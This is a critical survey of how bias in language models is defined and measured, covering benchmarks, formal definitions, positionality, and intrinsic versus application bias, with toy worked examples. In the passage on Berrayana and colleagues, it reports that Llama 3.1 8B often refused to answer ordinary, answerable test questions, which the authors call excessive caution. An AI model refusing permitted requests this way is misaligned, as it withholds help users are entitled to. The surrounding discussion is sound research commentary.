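The researchers then used four prompts from earlier work to instruct three of the larger models to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and most sharply on the normative tests. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences made the models report more differences where there were none.

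A model can get a low score for difference awareness by getting facts wrong as well as by ignoring differences between groups. One question is whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. A model that picks the wrong country treats the two as different, but it loses as many points as a model that answers that they are equal. The experiment with prompts largely avoids this problem. Asking a model to be unbiased doesn't remove its knowledge of the labour market, so the change in its answers must come from how it interprets fairness.

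The normative tests depend on values that many people reject. The answer key for one test favours greater efforts to recruit from certain underrepresented groups, so a model whose answers opposed affirmative action would score low. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest choosing the tests whose values suit the application. They also advise against averaging the eight scores, although their own comparison with capability combines all eight.

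Many tests of bias assume that a model should treat all groups the same. According to a review of 37 earlier tests, a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them while ignoring group differences entirely. HELM, for example, defines social bias as a "systematic asymmetry in language choice". By that definition, advice that treats hijabs differently from baseball caps could count as biased.

### Two surveys of the research

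Researchers had been asking for clearer definitions for some time. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software. They compared the harm that each paper gave as its reason for studying bias with the harm that its method could measure or reduce. (A paper can appear in several rows.)

| kind of harm | papers that give it as a reason | papers whose methods address it |
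|---|---|---|
| allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| questionable correlations with features of a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The most serious finding, in the first row, is that papers often justified measuring stereotypes by suggesting that they might affect the screening of job applications, but never tested any screening. Blodgett and colleagues quote Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on word vectors as an example. They also quote Brunet and colleagues' warning about "problematic biases" in translation and hiring, which doesn't explain what those biases would be or whom they would hurt. Later experiments, such as the one in which models acted as loan officers, come closer to measuring allocation.

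Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations to researchers. The first is to draw on research outside computing about language and social hierarchies, and to treat representational harm as wrong in itself, not only as a possible cause of other harms. The second is to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The third is to study the experiences of the people affected and question who has the power to decide what gets built.

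African American English shows what the first two recommendations add. Several papers had found that software for labelling parts of speech made more mistakes on this dialect, and others that software for detecting abuse rated it as more offensive. All of them reported a difference in performance. But rating the dialect as more offensive can also get people's posts removed or make them change how they write. It reinforces an old belief that the dialect is bad English, which already disadvantages its speakers in schools, housing and courts. The same error rate for a dialect without this history would do less damage. When an Apple employee asked why the company's work on English dialects for Siri left out African American English, their boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". Testing the finished software could reveal the resulting errors but not the reason for them.

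Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson found that the recommendations had made little difference. They examined 189 papers from four major conferences and publishers over ten years. By their count, 155 had no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 offered only examples, such as a translation program that refers to a doctor as a man, and 94 offered only mathematics. Only three papers, including the comparison of GPT-2 with American jobs, explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining bias.

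The figure of 155 somewhat overstates the problem, because a formula is a definition even if it doesn't explain why the result matters. One of the 94 papers, for example, clearly defines gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the numbers of pictures of each gender. It is fairer to say that about a third of the papers conveyed the meaning of bias only through examples, while half defined a quantity without stating whom the bias harms.

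The review also found that 151 of the papers studied gender, and 138 of those treated it as binary. Several authors explained that suitable data were easy to get. This supports Blodgett and colleagues' concern that researchers measure what is convenient instead of what matters most. Caste, for example, received very little attention.

### The case for formal definitions

Despite these criticisms, a formula is useful for studying prejudice because other people can show what is wrong with it. Because StereoSet's scoring rule was public, critics could run it again with the groups swapped, and they found that it often rewarded a preference for common words. The 2021 audit of StereoSet's sentences was possible for the same reason. A claim that a model "perpetuates injustice" is much harder to check, and two people could accept it while meaning different things.

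Formal definitions also make it easier to see where people disagree. Gallegos and colleagues write several conditions for fairness in one notation. For instance, one requires a neutral word to be equally likely for every group, and another requires the model to match a chosen dataset. Someone who prefers the first can see exactly what the second permits. Gallegos and colleagues don't choose between the conditions, because they think the right one depends on the setting and on people's values.

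The work on difference awareness shows that a formula need not assume that groups should always be alike. Wang and colleagues criticise standard measures and replace them with two simple fractions. These still depend on a social judgement, but it is now in the answer key, where anyone can read the question about the hijab and dispute the expected answer. That seems better than leaving the judgement in an unstated assumption that every gap is bad.

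An answer key can cover only cases that someone has thought of. It also cannot settle whether a system should exist at all, a question that Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to ask. A formula can provide evidence of unfair treatment, but people still have to decide what the evidence means for the groups concerned.

### Replacing "bias" with "positionality"

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the word "bias" for most uses of language models. In *From Bias to Positionality*, they argue that bias is always a deviation from some standard. The law or a test can supply that standard for a program that approves loans. But when a model writes a story or holds a conversation, they argue, there is no decision to audit and no standard to deviate from. The user may even want a distinctive voice.

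Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest asking about a model's "positionality", the social position its text seems to come from. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that people always see the world from a particular social position and should acknowledge it. Some researchers do this in a short statement about their own background. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that users treat a model's text as if someone were speaking, and often trust it too much because it sounds neutral. They don't claim that models are people or have experiences.

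Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers, from the training text through post-training and hidden instructions to the conversation itself. At each layer, they distinguish its makers' position, the behaviour those makers intended and the behaviour that resulted. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, intended to filter out harmful pages, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. An analysis of the makers' intention alone would miss this effect, which would also be hard to trace from the finished model alone.

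The layers are a useful addition. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a prompt explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. If that result holds more widely, a single political bias score for a model would be a poor measure of what its users see.

The argument against "bias" is less convincing. Open-ended text does allow comparisons, like the one Huang and colleagues made between texts about bakers and accountants. This kind of test requires only a judgement that the two jobs deserve similar treatment, not an outside figure for how positive a story should be. Murray-Rust and colleagues' argument is stronger where a definition needs an outside figure, such as the proportion of fictional plumbers who should be women.

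Describing a model's position also doesn't show whether there is anything wrong with it. A model that wrote contemptuously about immigrants would have a position, and its developer could disclose it without making the text any less harmful. Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to be able to contest a model's position, but anyone who does so will appeal to some standard of fairness or accuracy. They also rely on outside audits to discover how models behave, and acknowledge that the concept of bias is useful in discussions of harm partly because researchers can formalise it and test for it.

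The proposal works better as a supplement to measures of bias than as a replacement. According to the proposal, "biased" always implies an unstated "relative to", and a developer's statement of position could supply the missing reference point. For instance, a developer might declare that stories set in the present should reflect the current workforce. Critics could then dispute that aim, and they could also check whether the model achieves it. Using the invented labour statistics from earlier, they would find that the toy model's share of women among teachers is 35 percentage points too low.

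## How the definitions agree and conflict

Every formal definition of bias requires choosing five things: a distribution (such as the probabilities of different jobs), a condition (what the model sees first, such as a pronoun), the words to compare, a distance that turns the comparison into a number, and a standard for what counts as unbiased. Murray-Rust and colleagues would like developers to state their standard, but that settles only one of the five choices.

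| definition | distribution | condition | words compared | distance | standard | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap between groups | jobs | pronoun | one job | absolute difference | the other pronoun | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0 |
| PMI difference | jobs | pronoun | one job | log ratio | the other pronoun | 2.60 | −0.56 | 0 |
| no group named | jobs | knitting | one job | log ratio | people who don't knit | 1.29 | −0.31 | 0 |
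| CrowS-Pairs | jobs | pronoun | one job | which is likelier | an even split | stereotype | stereotype | tie |
| StereoSet | jobs | pronoun | two jobs | which is likelier | an even split | – | – | – |
| word vectors | pronouns | job | "she", "he" | difference in cosines | equal cosines | 0.88 | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| equal shares | pronouns | job | "she", "he" | total variation | half each | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
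| real world | pronouns | job | "she", "he" | difference | the workforce | 0.05 | −0.125 | −0.35 |
| training text | pronouns | job | "she", "he" | difference | the corpus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resnik's first formula | pronouns | job | "she", "he" | 1 / KL divergence | overall shares | 1.8 | 29.3 | infinite |

Where a score has a direction, a positive number means a lean towards "she" (or towards people who knit). StereoSet compares two jobs, so it doesn't score a single job on its own. The social sense of bias has no row because it doesn't produce a number. It gives reasons for preferring one standard to another.

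### Why "teacher" changes verdict

In the rows where the model predicts the job, "teacher" is neutral. In the rows where it predicts the pronoun, "teacher" leans male unless the standard already allows for the corpus's shortage of "she". (Resnik's score is infinite only because the formula takes an inverse.)

The conflict doesn't depend on the toy numbers. For any two groups a and b and any job w, Bayes' rule gives

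P(a | w) / P(b | w) = [P(w | a) / P(w | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

If each job is equally likely for both groups, the first factor on the right is 1, so the ratio on the left is P(a)/P(b) for every job. That ratio equals 1 only if the two groups are equally common. So if one group appears more often, a model that gives both groups the same job probabilities cannot give any job equal shares of the two groups. For "teacher", the ratio is 1 × 400/600 = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A job in this corpus could have equal shares only if it were 1.5 times as likely after "she" as after "he".

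On a log scale, the two definitions differ by the same amount for every job. The log odds of "she" for a job are the PMI difference plus log(400/600), which is −0.41. This moves "nurse" from 2.60 to 2.20, "doctor" from −0.56 to −0.97 and "teacher" from 0 to −0.41. The definitions therefore differ only in whether the bias about a job includes the higher overall frequency of "he" in the corpus.

Researchers have disagreed about which pronoun preferences count as bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that treated a Dutch model's general preference for male pronouns as evidence of bias but disregarded links between pronouns and professions, because Dutch has grammatical gender. Kurita and colleagues instead divided out the general preference and kept the links.

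Similar conflicts exist between fairness tests for decision programs. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites proofs that a program generally cannot be equally well calibrated for two groups and also find the same share of the deserving cases in each. It can do both only if it makes no mistakes or if the two groups have the same underlying rate of deserving cases.

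### A framework with a stated reference

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, build the choice of standard into the definition. Like Shah and colleagues, they define bias as a divergence from a chosen reference, but for a concept's associations with a set of groups. To calculate it, they take the strength of the concept's association with each group, divide by the total so that the strengths add up to 1, and measure the distance D from a reference distribution p₀:

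bias = D( normalise(s₁, …, sₖ), p₀ )

HELM took its two bias scores from this framework.

"Teacher" is still ambiguous after a researcher names the reference. Its strengths normalise to 0.4 and 0.6 if they are counts, but to 0.5 and 0.5 if they are the word's probabilities after each pronoun. The researcher therefore also has to say whether the strengths adjust for how common each group is.

Bommasani and Liang also prove that several older measures based on a difference between two associations are special cases "up to scaling", but the scaling varies from word to word. For "nurse" and "doctor", it turns equal differences into 0.86 and 0.27.

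To decide whether to trust a measure, they borrow eight tests from the social sciences:

| test | what it asks | result for their measures |
|---|---|---|
| face validity | do obvious cases come out as expected? | yes, except that "librarian" leaned male in Wikipedia |
| content validity | does the formula match the definition? | yes, by construction |
| convergent validity | does it agree with trusted measures? | none existed, but word counts and human judgements correlated at 0.90 over eight jobs |
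| predictive validity | does it predict something related? | it correlated with employment |
| hypothesis validity | does it help to answer research questions? | they used it to study GPT-2 and debiasing |
| consequential validity | does using it do good? | HELM adopted it, but its effects are unknown |
| agreement between annotators | do people label the text alike? | yes (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79) |
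| sensitivity | do small changes alter the ranking? | rank correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 |

The sensitivity test varied the word lists, the distance and the normalisation method, but not the reference. In the toy corpus, the choice of reference is what changes the order of the three jobs.

For the employment test, Bommasani and Liang compared bias in word vectors with US labour statistics for 104 occupations. Across the decades from 1900 to 2000, average gender bias in the vectors had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the imbalance in employment. That figure rests on about ten points, and any two quantities that moved steadily in one direction over the century would correlate strongly. In a harder test, which compared individual occupations in recent data, the correlation was 0.42. WEAT's was 0.51, so the new measure's advantage is that it handles more than two groups, not that it predicts better.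 The correlation was only 0.05 for Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure and 0.07 for Ethayarajh and colleagues'. The published version of the paper, Bommasani and Liang (2024), suggests that both did badly because they rely on a single direction from principal component analysis. The log ratio that Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure approximates is probably not the cause, since it tracked women's share of each job well when Valentini and colleagues calculated it from word counts.

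Bommasani and Liang then compared GPT-2's training text with the model's internal representations of that text and with 250,000 texts sampled from the model without a prompt. The representations were more gender-biased than the training text, but the sampled texts were slightly less biased. They infer that a model can have a bias that doesn't show in its output but might appear there after further training for an application. Some of the difference may come from the measurement methods, because they measured the texts by counting gendered words near each job and the representations with a classifier trained on people's judgements. On the same Wikipedia text, people's judgements gave a stronger gender bias than word counts for seven of eight jobs. For "nurse", the scores were 0.373 from judgements and 0.097 from word counts.

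### Mistakes in measuring the same thing

If two measures make the same five choices but disagree, at least one is wrong. Measures that make different choices can disagree and both be right.

Bommasani and Liang re-examined eight attempts to remove bias from word vectors. Each attempt had lowered the score it targeted, but by the new measure, bias fell in one case, stayed the same in another and rose in six. Five of the six increases came from methods that targeted a score Manzini and colleagues had proposed in 2019. That score is clearly mistaken because, for two groups, it is proportional to the sum of a word's cosines with "man" and "woman", whereas other measures use the difference. A word can therefore score high by being close to both groups, which is not what "bias" means. On the toy vectors, the sum is 1.10 for "nurse", 1.29 for "doctor" and 1.39 for "teacher", so the job with the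 most even split gets the highest score.

Test sentences also introduce errors into bias scores. Delobelle and colleagues scored the same gendered words and professions in several templates that are supposed to add no meaning. Scores from "There is the ___" had a slight negative correlation with scores from "The ___ is there", even though the two templates contain the same words. The results were more stable when they used the vector of the inserted word instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

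Newer tests also give conflicting results. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models by three methods, using the same nationalities throughout. Llama 3.1 8B came last on multiple-choice questions, second when another model judged its answers, and third on differences in sentiment. It often replied that a question was not answerable. In one question, a British friend had been rude to all the guests at a party, and the model declined to say who "is a rude guest". The test counted this as a wrong answer and therefore as bias, but excessive caution is a different fault from prejudice against Iranians or the British. The judging method also has a problem, because the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of the five models being ranked.

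Some disagreements have both causes. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) found that tests based on word probabilities and tests based on generated text disagreed about misgendering in roughly 20 per cent of cases. If both tests measured only the next word, counting enough outputs would reproduce the probabilities. But longer texts can misgender someone in ways other than a wrong pronoun, and a test of pronoun probabilities does not measure these.

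### From the model to the application

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's vectors or probabilities, and extrinsic bias is bias in what an application does with them. The distinction was clear for word vectors, and many papers assumed that reducing intrinsic bias would reduce extrinsic bias. Doan and colleagues consider the distinction hard to apply to large models that researchers can study only through prompts.

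In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of systems. They raised or lowered the bias in word vectors, then used the vectors in programs that worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each program, they compared the WEAT effect size with the gap between groups in precision (the share of its detections that were right) and in recall (the share of real cases it found). They found no correlation that held across all the tests. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec vectors but absent with fastText, which builds vectors from pieces of words. For English hate speech, the gap in recall rose with the WEAT effect size when they adjusted the finished vectors, but fell as the effect size rose when they edited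 the training text.

WEAT and the application tests disagreed partly because they used different words. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Similarly, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a strong correlation that vanished (r² = 0.025) once the intrinsic score used different sentences from the application. For pronouns, much of the original disagreement was measurement error. Hate speech looks like a different question, because how easily a program recognises abuse of women need not depend on whether "woman" is close to "family" in the vectors. Even for pronouns, WEAT could not replace the application test, since a program whose vectors had a WEAT score of zero still performed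 noticeably differently on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether short tests at least pick out the least biased model for realistic writing. They had chat models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They applied three formulas to the short tests and to the writing. Neutrality is twice HELM's distance from equal shares, averaged over occupations. Skew keeps the direction of each lean:

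skew = average of P(male) − P(female) over occupations

The third formula averages the lean towards the stereotype. The toy model scores 0.48 on neutrality but only −0.05 on skew, because its female nurses almost cancel out its male doctors and teachers. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of formula and writing task, when about three would be expected by chance. The three writing tasks also gave conflicting results. The 2025 version of *Bias in Language Models* reports no significant correlation between scores on the standard tests and on longer output.

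Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, seem to contradict this. They gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models WinoBias sentences and measured how much more often each model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this once from the models' word probabilities and once from the models' answers to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In their view, earlier studies failed to find a link partly because those studies used different measures for the two kinds of bias.

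Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, on the same sentences, while Lum and colleagues compared models across different tasks. Bias scores can also correlate strongly across occupations even when their size changes a lot. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 per cent when the researchers switched from probabilities to a prompt without examples. (In the same table, Llama 3 8B and Mistral have identical scores in every column for that prompt type, which is probably a copying error.) As with OLMo's training text, the order of the occupations carries over better than the size of the skew.

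The link between the two kinds of bias may also depend on how developers adapt a model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, since some studies of fine-tuned models found weak links and studies of prompting found stronger ones. That pattern is plausible because only fine-tuning changes the model.

### Words about a group and service to its members

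Most of the application tests above still concern text about women. Cabello and colleagues point out a separate problem, that a program might work badly for women who use it. They use "association bias" for systematic differences in how a model represents the words for different groups, and "empirical fairness" for equal performance for users from those groups.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary population from the north, east, west and south. Everyone uses the same words for positive, neutral and negative feelings, but each group also uses the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners, for instance, use "northern" this way, and northerners never use the word. A program that learns to recognise sentiment from these texts will associate "northern" with negative feelings. Removing that association doesn't help northerners as users, because their texts don't contain the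 word, and it takes away information the program needs to recognise sentiment in southerners' texts.

The example is slightly weaker than Cabello and colleagues suggest. Half of its words are negative, so a program that knew nothing about "northern" would still guess "negative" and be right, though with less confidence. If negative words were rarer, it would get those texts wrong. They are still right that correcting a program's associations with the word for a group improves the service to its members only if they use the word more than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and give counterexamples, such as Democrats on Twitter mentioning the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. The association may still be harmful, since northerners may have to read what the program writes about them.

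Their experiment is less persuasive than their example. For 13 BERT-era models, they compared three association scores with the gap in how well each model predicted the words that men and women chose to fill a blank. Which models came out as most biased often depended on the score, and none of the scores had the expected relationship with fairness. In their published figures, the size of the bias on Kurita and colleagues' score has a correlation of about −0.03 with the gap in how often the model's first guess was correct. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The gap was also below two percentage points in every model, so there was little unfairness to predict.

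### Associations and decisions in current models

Much of this evidence comes from obsolete models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested Chilean surnames on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Surnames in Santiago cluster by class and neighbourhood, so they can suggest someone's social status without naming a group.

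The study measured association by having each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for a given surname. Upper-class surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. In all eight, they also outscored a control group of rare surnames with no link to class. The study measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name.

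The models had large associations but showed almost no corresponding bias in their decisions. For five models, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The results for the other three were less precise, but none showed a clear advantage for upper-class names. Gemini, which had the strongest association, treated the candidates almost the same.

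The study also reports a correlation of 0.20 between association and decisions across the eight models. This is weak evidence, because a sample of eight is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and because the decisions hardly varied. The near-zero effects are more informative, but they come from clear profiles with explicit weights for each kind of evidence, which left little room for a surname to matter. Upper-class names had no reliable advantage in a version without the weights either, though real applications can be vaguer still.

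Qwen 3.7 Max gave candidates lower scores when it saw a surname than when it saw none, by about 3 points for upper-class and common surnames and 6 for rare ones. Comparing the surname groups only with each other would not have shown that scores fell for all of them.

A model's stated opinions, like its associations, can be a poor guide to what it writes. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied stereotypes in Nepal, found that agreeing with a stereotype correlated weakly, and often negatively, with reproducing it in a completion. Asking a model whether it agrees with a statement and asking it to complete a text are different conditions, so neither result shows that the other is wrong.

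Some of the Chilean surnames are likewise more common in rich neighbourhoods, so the association test measures what a model has learned about Santiago. Only the decision test can show whether the model uses that association to an applicant's disadvantage.
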